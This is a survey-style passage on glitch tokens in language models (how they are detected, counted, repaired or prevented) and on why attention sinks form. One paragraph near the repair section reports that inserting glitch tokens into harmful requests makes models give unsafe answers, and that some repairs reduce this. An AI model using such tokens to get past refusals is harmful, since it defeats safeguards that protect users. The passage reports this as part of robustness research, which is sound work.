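GlitchProber, the detector from Zhang and colleagues, identifies glitch tokens from the network's internal activity as it processes each token. In Llama 2, glitch tokens produced unusual attention weights and unusually scattered values in the feed-forward layers. The differences were largest in the later layers.

GlitchProber first prompts the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary, and labels the tokens it fails to repeat as glitches and the rest as normal. For each of these tokens, it records attention weights and feed-forward values from some of the model's layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) and compresses them to 75 numbers. It uses these to train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between the normal and glitch tokens. The classifier then sorts the remaining 90% of the vocabulary. GlitchProber reports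 a token that the classifier labels as a glitch only if the model also fails to repeat it.

This saves time because the classifier needs only one pass through the network per token, while a full repetition test needs about 20, one for each token of the answer. On the same five models, GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model, GlitchHunter took almost eight hours, and the full search took 27.

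The detector's precision was 100%, but its final repetition test guarantees that, because Zhang and colleagues also define glitch tokens by repetition. Recall averaged 64.47%, so the detector missed over a third of the glitch tokens. Their abstract gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86, but the main comparison gives 0.78, and only 0.78 is consistent with a recall of 64%. Without the final test, the average F1 score fell to about 0.52, so the classifier alone is not very reliable.

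### Searching for uncertainty

Li and colleagues assume that glitch tokens lie close together, and Zhang and colleagues assume that those in a small sample resemble the rest. Wu (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, avoids both assumptions by searching for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

```
H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … )
```

Here p_1, p_2 and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. H is zero if one token is certain, and two bits if four tokens each have a probability of 1/4. H should be low when the model is asked to repeat a normal token, but it may be high when the token's embedding doesn't identify its string.

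Computing H for the whole vocabulary would again mean running the model on every token. GlitchMiner instead estimates it from the gradient of H with respect to the current token's embedding. For a nearby token b, the entropy is approximately

```
H(b) ≈ H(a) + gradient(a) · (e_b − e_a)
```

where a is the current token and e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. The search runs the model on promising neighbours and continues from there. In tests on ten models from five families, Wu reports better accuracy and fewer queries than earlier detectors needed. The average gain in efficiency was just over 10%.

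The method needs access to the weights to compute gradients. It is also likely to miss tokens that a model gets wrong with high confidence. For example, DeepSeek-V3 reads "VERTISEMENT" as "ADVERTISEMENT", and if it assigns the longer word a probability near 1, the entropy will be low.

### Testing every token

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) return to testing behaviour directly. Their framework, GlitchQuiz, is inspired by how people acquire language, and they report that it outperforms earlier detectors. For GlitchPatch, several of the same researchers later used GlitchQuiz's three types of task on the full vocabularies of ten models. The model must repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character and count its characters. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of these.

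The tests can be run with only the vocabulary and the model's answers, without access to the weights, but they take a lot of compute. Running three tasks on each of the 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary takes almost 745,000 prompts, each with an answer of up to 64 tokens.

The tests themselves define what a glitch token is, so precision and recall don't apply in the usual way. In the GlitchPatch experiments, the same settings always gave the same labels, but wording the tests differently could change the labels. The tests also miss failures that appear only in longer contexts. They check one token at a time, so they can't find the improbable token pairs that Jang and colleagues describe, in which each token may be harmless by itself.

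### Why the counts disagree

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. In the GlitchPatch experiments, Tang and colleagues found between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B). The models differ, but that can't be the main reason, since the counts for Llama 2 7B are just as far apart:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
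|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every prompt, among the most suspicious 2% | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | A wrong answer in repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A wrong answer in repetition | 6,425 | 20% |

The last two rows are for the chat version of the model. The figure of 2,300 comes from dividing the average number of tokens GlitchHunter found, 1,494, by its recall of 65%.

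Counts of glitch tokens differ partly because studies disagree on how wrong an answer has to be. Li and colleagues mention the German word "wurden" ("were"), which the larger Llama 2 chat model repeated as "werden" ("to become"). Suppose the model gave "werden" a probability of 50% and "wurden" 40%. These numbers are invented, but "werden" must have been more probable, because the model picked the most probable token. Li and colleagues would count "wurden" as a glitch token because the answer was wrong. Land and Bartolo would count it as normal because 40% is far above their 1% threshold. Their definition selects tokens that the model can hardly produce at all, while Li and colleagues' also includes near misses on common words.

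The number of glitch tokens found also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used only the repetition task but counted almost three times as many failures as Li and colleagues, who used three tasks on the same model. Li and colleagues showed the model three worked examples and wrote the beginning of its answer, while Zhang and colleagues only asked it to repeat the token and "return it back". A chat model can fail the second prompt by misunderstanding the request. The choice of prompt also affects a detector's measured recall. GlitchHunter's recall on this model was 65% in its developers' tests, but only 30% against Zhang and colleagues' longer list.

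Some failures have nothing to do with training on the token. Li and colleagues counted it as a failure when GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word. Almost half of the glitch tokens they found in GPT-4 consisted only of punctuation and other symbols, which are easy to confuse with the quotation marks around the string. Given a token made of an apostrophe, a comma and a line break, GPT-4 replied that the string was empty.

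The broader definitions also include many tokens that are common in ordinary use. Li and colleagues counted glitch tokens in ShareGPT-90k, a collection of chatbot conversations. Tokens that GPT-4 had failed on made up 2.6% of the collection's 415 million tokens, or almost 11 million occurrences. Tokens that appear this often are unlikely to have been rare in training.

The glitch tokens of the two Llama 2 chat models overlapped by only about a third, even though the models have the same tokenizer and very similar training data. A token that is rare for one should be rare for the other, so many of the failures must depend on something other than rarity, such as the size of the model or small differences in its weights.

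The length task is an obvious suspect for the high rates in GlitchPatch, because counting is harder than copying. Tang and colleagues provide counts for narrower definitions, which make it possible to check:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
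| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Across all ten models, tokens that fail only the length task make up 15% to 29% of the total. Even on the repetition task alone, 6.8% to 9.6% of each vocabulary fails, about ten times as much as Land and Bartolo usually found. The strictness of the repetition test therefore explains more of the gap than the length task does.

A developer who wants to find wasted vocabulary entries needs the narrow count. The broader count is more useful to a company that passes product codes through a model, because any copying error matters there, even one on a well-trained token.

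### Is miscounting letters the same failure?

Llama 2's chat model gave the length of "Bitmap" as seven, although the word has six letters. Li and colleagues score each of three tasks (repetition, spelling and length) as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then negate the total. A token with a score of −2 or higher is a glitch token. If the model repeats and spells "Bitmap" correctly, the score is −(1 + 1 + 0) = −2, so "Bitmap" counts as a glitch token, although it would count as normal if repetition were the only test.

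A model can repeat a word by recognising its token and producing the same one. Counting the word's letters requires much more knowledge, because the model must have learned how the token is spelled. *The “spelling miracle”*, a post about spelling in GPT-3, discusses research into how models learn this. The mechanism remains unclear, but models seem to learn more about characters when the tokenizer splits related words in more varied ways. The letters of a common word could therefore still be hard to count, even if its embedding is well trained, when the word nearly always appears as the same single token.

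Comparing models of different sizes gives some evidence that these are separate failures. Each pair in the table has the same vocabulary size and comes from the same family:

| Models compared | Repetition failures | Length-only failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | 11,733 and 10,049 (14% fewer) | 5,447 and 2,390 (56% fewer) |
| Gemma-4-E4B and 31B | 23,464 and 21,740 (7% fewer) | 13,135 and 6,485 (51% fewer) |

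The larger model makes fewer than half as many pure counting errors, but only slightly fewer repetition errors. This would make sense if counting depended mainly on the model's general ability and repetition mainly on the token. The comparison is imperfect because the models in a pair may also differ in their training.

Tang and colleagues defend the length task by noting that at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes it. They conclude that the failures are mostly specific to certain tokens and not just a general weakness at counting. The pass rate shows that the models can usually count, but the failing tokens don't necessarily have defective embeddings, because some strings are harder to count than others. A long variable name or a row of 17 hyphens could cause errors even if the model had seen it thousands of times.

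A better test would compare tokens of the same length and type that occurred at different rates in training. If the rare ones failed the length task much more often, miscounting would be a mild symptom of under-training. OLMo's public training data would make this test possible. Until someone runs it, it is better to count tokens that fail only the length task separately, because a wrong letter count alone is weak evidence that a token is defective.

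## Can glitch tokens be repaired or prevented?

Developers can repair most glitch tokens in a finished model without retraining it. The best published method fixes, on average, about 85% of the tokens that a model fails to repeat, spell or count correctly. Preventing glitch tokens requires changing the tokenizer or the training text before the model is trained, and no available measure addresses every cause.

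The obvious repair is to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on correct answers, but this can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 3,000 questions and answers about repeating strings. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 45% to 23%, which is no better than guessing. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 13% to under 1%. The four repairs below are therefore designed to confine their changes to glitch tokens.

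### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber's repair leaves the weights alone and corrects the model's internal activity while it runs. Zhang and colleagues first looked for two groups of neurons in the feed-forward layers: those that are active for over 99% of normal tokens, and those that are active for none. When the model processes a known glitch token, GlitchProber changes the value a of each of these neurons:

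```
usually active:  a ← a + β
never active:    a ← a / α
```

The numbers β and α depend on how much glitch tokens differ from normal ones on average. GlitchProber corrects the same layers it examines for detection, leaving out the last few because changing them made the repair less effective. It fixed 50% of the glitch tokens in five models but lowered Llama 2's MMLU score by 3.6 points.

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues published together with GlitchQuiz, changes the embedding matrix instead. In outline, it mixes the glitch token's row with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours:

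```
e_new = (1 − w) × e_old + w × e_neighbours
```

It tries values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keeps the old row if no mixture works better. The edit is permanent, so it doesn't slow the model down. But in a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

GlitchProber and GlitchEdit both make a glitch token's representation more normal before it reaches the later layers. Neither adds information about the characters in the token, so they probably work best when the original embedding already contains some of that information.

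Training can add that information. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, attach a small trainable branch to feed-forward weight matrices in the later layers:

```
W′ = W + λ × A × B
```

W is the original matrix, which stays frozen. A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same size as W. Training only A and B is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, as in Llama 2, it contains 45 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 60,000. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise.

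GlitchCleaner fixed 86.88% of the glitch tokens in five models, and 95% in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. But Fan and colleagues trained the branch on the same tokens and prompt that they used for testing, so it may have partly memorised the answers. In a later comparison with differently worded tests that also covered spelling and length, GlitchCleaner fixed only 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens.

The switch leaves the model's behavior unchanged on prompts without glitch tokens. When it is on, the branch affects every word in the prompt and the reply. With GlitchCleaner, the small Gemma model's score on a mathematics test fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, while its MMLU score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%. Only questions that turn the switch on should be affected, so these changes suggest that many ordinary test questions contain a token on the list.

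### Replacing the token

A developer can also leave the network as it is and change the tokens it receives. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, they could delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token "rastructure", so the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. But without that rule, "Infrastructure" becomes three tokens instead of one, and the model fails on a word it used to handle correctly.

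Tang and colleagues measured this side effect by deleting the final merge rule of every glitch token in the model. This repaired about 12,000 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (40.73%) but broke about 14,200 of the 218,869 normal tokens (6.48%), so the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Deleting further levels of merges broke more normal tokens and didn't consistently repair more glitch tokens.

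GlitchPatch keeps all the merge rules and acts after the tokenizer has finished. If the final sequence contains the number for "rastructure", GlitchPatch replaces that number with the numbers of normal tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because its final sequence never contains the number for "rastructure".

To find a replacement, GlitchPatch considers the ways of covering the string with normal tokens, including tokens that played no part in its merge history. For example, "rastructure" could become "ra" and "structure", or "rast", "ruct" and "ure", if all of these are normal tokens. GlitchPatch ranks the options by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail in short tests. It then tries the best eight in full. Each must pass one test of repetition, one of spelling and one of length, and 12 further tests determine its score:

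```
U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8
```

"Passed" is the number of tests the model passes with the original token, "fixed" and "broken" are the numbers it newly passes and newly fails with the replacement, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passes four tests with the original token. A replacement that fixes six tests, breaks none and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it also breaks one test, its score drops to −0.005. GlitchPatch accepts only replacements that score above 0.05, and the highest-scoring one must pass four more tests before it enters the table of replacements.

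With this search, GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% of the glitch tokens in each of three models. When Tang and colleagues instead split every glitch token into single characters or bytes, they fixed at most 54% in the same models.

Replacing a glitch token can work only if the model understands text that its tokenizer would normally split another way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* by splitting whole prompts at random or into single characters. The table shows the share of normal performance that three instruction-following models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

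| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models did much worse. When asked for a recipe, one produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues argue that both kinds of model understand the text but treat it as misspelt. A base model continues in the same style, while a model trained on separate instructions and responses writes a normal reply. GlitchPatch is therefore probably safer for assistants than for base models, though it changes far less of the text than these experiments did.

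Smaller tokens also make letters easier to count. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B single characters, its accuracy at counting a letter in a string rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Some of GlitchPatch's success on spelling and length may come from this effect rather than from avoiding a poor embedding. The effect can't explain most of the result, because GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2% of the tokens that failed the repetition task.

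### How well the repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models, using the same list of glitch tokens for each model. The table shows average fix rates and times, and the total number of normal tokens broken, out of about 1.58 million. Preparation times are for eight A100 graphics processors.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
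|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch fixed the most tokens in every model, but its developers ran the comparison, and GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did worse than in their own studies. The averages change only slightly when repetition is the sole test, so the broader definition of a glitch token is not the main reason. Speed estimates also vary. Fan and colleagues measured 12 tokens per second with a simple version of GlitchProber and 66 without it, a much greater slowdown than 9%.

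GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its table lists only glitch tokens, so text without one reaches the model as the same sequence and produces the same probabilities. This guarantee doesn't cover normal words that share a prompt with a glitch token. Tang and colleagues tested those with 1,500 questions about the surrounding text, and GlitchPatch corrected six wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong. Its practical advantage is small, because the other methods broke fewer than 0.05% of normal tokens.

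In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens (1,473) have no possible replacement. These are single bytes or similarly short units, and a single byte can't be divided. Another 5.6% have possible replacements, but none scored high enough. Longer tokens usually have more possible replacements. GlitchPatch fixed 98.7% of the tokens with more than 50 and 85.4% of those with one to three.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the repairs help with practical tasks, using 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens in each of five models.

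| Task | Original | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a named entity | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Using a name correctly in program code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

Even with GlitchPatch, almost a third of the answers were wrong. Some of these errors would probably occur with ordinary words too, especially on questions about obscure names. A company that needs exact copies of product codes would still have to check the output.

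Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1% and GlitchEdit to 8.8%. In the original GlitchEdit study, the rate fell much further, from 96.36% to 2.87%. The starting rates probably differ so much because that study used glitch tokens in deliberate attacks, while Tang and colleagues picked them at random.

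A GlitchPatch replacement table works for only one version of a model, so the developer must rebuild it after any further training. The company that runs the model has to install it, because users normally send text rather than token numbers. GlitchPatch also does not fix the improbable token pairs that Jang and colleagues found, unless one of the tokens fails on its own.

### Matching the tokenizer to the training text

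Newer models have fewer glitch tokens, but the improvement can be slow. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 in the first version of Mistral-7B and 1,020 in the third. They attributed the drop to larger and broader training data. In the GlitchPatch experiments, however, Qwen3.8-27B had only 5% fewer glitch tokens than Qwen3.6-27B.

The most direct way to prevent glitch tokens is to build the tokenizer from the text that will train the model. The best evidence comes from OLMo, which reused GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo found that far more tokens failed in OLMo than in GPT-NeoX.

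The main drawback is a loss of flexibility. The developer has to choose and filter the training text first, can't reuse an existing tokenizer, and can't change the text much afterwards. If the filtering removes a forum's counting threads, the usernames in them won't get tokens. But fragments such as "rastructure" would remain, because byte-pair encoding produces them from any text.

### Removing the fragments

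Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, estimate that such fragments make up about 10% of some widely used vocabularies. They identify them partly by a ratio:

```
R = F_1 / (F_1 + F_2)
```

F_1 is how often the token appears in a large text sample after all merges, and F_2 is how often longer tokens built from it appear. The piece " includ" has a low ratio because it nearly always becomes part of a word such as " include" or " including". A second test keeps useful pieces such as "re", which can appear before many different tokens.

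LiteToken can remove fragments from a trained model. It first tokenizes the text as usual, so the merge rules still work. It then splits any remaining fragments and merges the pieces again where a better combination exists. For example, " cor" and "ruptions" become " corruption" and "s". Sun and colleagues found that models needed no further training, kept their overall performance and coped better with misspellings. Removing 10% of the vocabulary would save 2.6% of the parameters in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only 0.5% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

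The method covers only tokens made of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. It would also keep " SolidGoldMagikarp", because no other token contains that string. F_2 is therefore zero, and the ratio is 1 if the string occurs in the sample.

An earlier paper, *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), reports that replacing rare tokens with their components never improved translation and often made it substantially worse. That approach shrinks the vocabulary, whereas newer methods add other tokens in place of those removed. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) describes a tokenizer that drops fragments that are no longer useful as it builds its vocabulary, and keeps adding tokens until it reaches the planned size. This reduced the number of tokens likely to be under-trained.

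*Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) keeps the fragments as hidden steps in the merging process and gives their places in the vocabulary to more frequent tokens. A fragment like "rastructure" could then still help to form "Infrastructure" but would never reach the model. The tokenizer takes longer to build, and its software has to be changed. The method shortened encoded text by 0.27% to 0.36%, compared with 1.5% to 3.8% from adding 2,000 tokens to the vocabulary. Shao expects rarely used tokens to be less well trained, but the measured benefit is in text length rather than model behaviour.

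### Training on different splits

Developers can also keep the vocabulary and vary how the tokenizer splits the training text. *StochasTok* (2025) presents a method that randomly splits some tokens into two smaller ones. "Infrastructure" might sometimes become "Inf" and "rastructure", which would give the model practice with "rastructure". Each split adds a token, so splitting one in every ten tokens makes the training text 10% longer. Developers can also apply the method to an existing model.

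Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested a Llama model with about a billion parameters on word games that require knowledge of letters. After the model was fine-tuned with normal tokenization, its accuracy dropped by 29.8% when the test text was split into tokens at random. Fine-tuning with random splits largely prevented the drop, without lowering accuracy on normal text or slowing the model down. The evidence for using random splits from the start of training is weaker, because Steger and colleagues tried this only on a model with 50 million parameters, which became only mildly more robust.

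These results suggest that varied splits would help with fragments and spelling, though the experiments did not test glitch tokens directly. Varied splits would not help with a token whose string is missing from the training text, because random splitting only produces smaller tokens.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads single bytes doesn't need a learned vocabulary, so it can't have a poorly trained entry for a username. There are only 256 possible bytes, and training text contains nearly all of those that valid text can use. The main drawback is longer input sequences. "Infrastructure" is one token in Qwen's vocabulary but 14 bytes, and a standard transformer would have to process each byte as a separate position.

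Newer byte-level models reduce the computation needed by grouping bytes as they process text. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small language model to decide where each group ends, based on how hard the next byte is to predict. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), the Byte Latent Transformer performs about as well as models with ordinary tokenizers at 8 billion parameters. An earlier byte-level model, ByT5, handles noisy text well.

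*Bolmo* (2025) shows that developers can build a byte-level model without training it from scratch. It converts existing models with ordinary tokenizers into byte-level models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. The converted models matched or exceeded leading models of similar size that use ordinary tokenizers, and came close to them in speed. However, all of these models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so it is unclear how well the approach works at larger sizes.

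Reading bytes gives a model access to a string's characters, but it doesn't make a rare string familiar. A byte-level model should be able to copy "SolidGoldMagikarp" letter by letter, yet could still know nothing about the Reddit user who chose the name.

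## What is an attention sink, and why do models form one?

Most language models have an attention sink, usually at the first position in the text, that attracts attention whatever token is there. These models depend on the sink in normal use, but some anomalous inputs, such as long runs of one repeated word, trigger the same mechanism at the wrong position. Researchers largely agree on how a sink forms inside a trained model but disagree about why training produces one.

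### Losing the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues found the sink while trying to run models on endless streams of text. The software that runs a model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but the models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens had left the cache.

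Xiao and colleagues measured the damage as perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced this to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. The model evidently needed some tokens from the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered.

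The damage varied between models, as did the number of first tokens needed to undo it:

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

One token was enough for three of these models. Llama-2-7B needed more, probably because most of its training samples began at a random point in a document and so had no consistent first token. Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by training small models with a special learned token at the start of every sample, and those models needed only that token.

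The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones in the cache. It ran stably over 4 million tokens and up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. It does not extend the model's memory, because the model can no longer use text that has left the cache.

Sinks are very common. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the attention heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The chat version had almost the same share as the base model, so sinks come from pre-training. In small models the team trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run.

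### How a sink forms

The process starts at the first position, where the token has no earlier tokens to attend to and so always gives itself a weight of 1. Its attention output is its own value vector, while every later position gets an average of several. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31,887 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary entries trigger the next step when placed first. The exceptions in the models tested were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their initial values, so an under-trained token can fail to trigger that step even in first position.

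An early feed-forward layer then amplifies the first token's hidden state. In many recent models, this layer multiplies two different projections of the same input. For a few neurons, both projections respond to nearly the same direction s, so the values they write into certain coordinates grow with the square of the match:

```
output_k ≈ c_k × (s · x)²
```

Here x is the layer's input, k is a coordinate of the hidden state, and c_k is a very large constant for those few coordinates. An input that matches s twice as well produces an output four times as large. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Llama 2 7B to the second layer, where neuron 7890 responds strongly to the first token and barely to the others. That neuron writes mainly to a few coordinates, including 2533.

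The result is a massive activation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations as typically fewer than ten values in a hidden representation that are some orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They persist because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the middle layers add too little to these coordinates to change them much. Layers near the end cancel them by adding large values of the opposite sign.

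The massive activation affects attention through normalisation. Most current models use a "pre-norm" design, which rescales a copy of the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward step. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, the usual formula is

```
norm(x)_i = √d × x_i / ‖x‖
```

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ the length of the vector. Suppose d is 4,096 and every coordinate is 1 or −1. The length is 64, as is √d, so normalisation changes nothing. Now set one coordinate to 2,000. The length rises to about 2,001, the large coordinate becomes 64, and all the others shrink to about 0.03. Almost everything specific to the token has disappeared, and any other token with the same massive activation would yield nearly the same vector.

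Later heads therefore compute almost the same key for the first position in every text. In a sink head, most queries point in a similar direction to that key, so the first position gets a high score. Gu and colleagues found that the angle between query and key matters more than the key's length, since the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are shorter than average. The first token's value vectors are also short, so the position adds little to the head's output even though it receives a lot of attention.

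Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks as well. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their hidden states develop much like the first token's.

### A head with nothing to read

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

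An invented example shows why such a head needs a sink. Suppose it processes "The dog barked", and none of the three tokens is relevant, so each gets a score of 0. Their value vectors are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). Without a sink, the softmax gives each a weight of 1/3, and the head adds (2, 2), an arbitrary mixture of the three tokens, to the hidden state.

If we add a beginning-of-sequence token with a score of 6 and a value of (0.1, 0), its exponential is 403.4, while each word's is 1. This token, the sink, gets a weight of 0.993 and each word gets 0.0025. The output is about (0.11, 0.01), roughly a twenty-fifth of its previous length. If an apostrophe with a score of 10 then appears, its exponential is 22,026 and it gets 98% of the weight. The sink therefore keeps the head's output small when there is no apostrophe, but still lets the head attend to one when it appears.

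The example also explains the collapse in the streaming experiments. When the sink's key leaves the cache, the weight on each word jumps from 0.0025 to 0.33, and the head adds its arbitrary mixture again. This happens in many heads and layers at once.

The short value vector is essential. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention weight on one position, its output is zero only when that position's value is zero. Without such a sink, several values could cancel out, but this would take a new combination of attention weights for every text.

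### Surplus attention

Gu and colleagues argue that the sink works as a bias, a fixed term that absorbs attention the head does not need. They tested this on models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, in which 18% of heads normally had a sink on the first token. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, 73% of heads used it as a sink and none used the first token. These models predicted text as well as models without the extra key. Adding an extra value without a key left the original sinks in place.

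They then replaced the zero vector with fixed value vectors of increasing length. With the longest vector, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key, and 26% used the first token again. This is good evidence that sinks serve as a place where attention has little effect, because a sink that contributed useful information would not need a value near zero.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the need to place surplus attention by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so the weights don't have to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45% to 2.5%, and prediction error rose slightly. Sinks returned in the small models when the researchers kept the sigmoid but rescaled the weights to sum to one. The constraint on the sum therefore matters more than the exponential function in the softmax.

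*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions a competing explanation, that the model uses the sink to store information for later. This is hard to apply to the first position, which can't receive information from later tokens. It is more plausible for sinks on later full stops or line breaks.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks let heads do nothing, and ask why so many heads need to. They argue that sinks limit how much attention mixes information between positions. After many rounds of mixing, the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart.

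They express this as a limit on how far a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

```
effect of i on j ≤ C^L × sum over all paths of (a_1 × a_2 × … × a_L)
```

A path is a chain of positions from i to j, with one step per layer. Each a is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a small term if the path stays at the same position. C limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Attention that goes to the sink is not available for the other steps, so the products shrink and the change spreads less.

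In Gemma 7B, replacing a word such as "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' hidden states much more when the beginning-of-sequence token was missing. But removing that token may also damage the model in ways unrelated to sinks. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the token always in first place, removing it eliminated nearly all the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its first token as much, the larger changes may be due to this damage rather than to the loss of the sink.

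The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues had compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Their lower threshold of 30% may hide the trend in Llama models, because nearly every head in the 8B model passes it.

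A third prediction is that training on longer texts strengthens sinks. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on samples of 128 tokens and much more common with longer samples. Later work by Sun and colleagues makes this result harder to interpret.

### Compressed representations

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) links sinks to another known pattern. If you stack the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix, a few directions account for much more of it in the middle layers than in the first or last layers. The paper shows that massive activations also cause this pattern.

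Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction in the matrix then accounts for at least

```
M / (M + R)
```

of the total, and for more if the other hidden states partly point the same way. If the first token has a squared length of 1,000,000 and 63 others have 100 each, the share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,006,300, or 99.4%.

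In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks and compression appeared in the same layers as the massive activation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first feed-forward layer at the first position of Llama 3 8B, no massive activation formed, the matrix did not compress, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85% to zero.

They propose that models work in three phases. The first fifth or so of the layers mixes information between tokens, the middle layers compress it while sinks limit further mixing, and roughly the last 15% refine the prediction. The link between massive activations and compression follows from the mathematics, but it does not by itself show that the model has condensed the text. One huge row is enough to make the whole matrix look simple, even if the hidden states of the other tokens remain as varied as before.

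### What is special about the first position?

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated three ways the first position differs from the others: it holds the beginning-of-sequence token, it has its own position encoding, and it attends only to itself.

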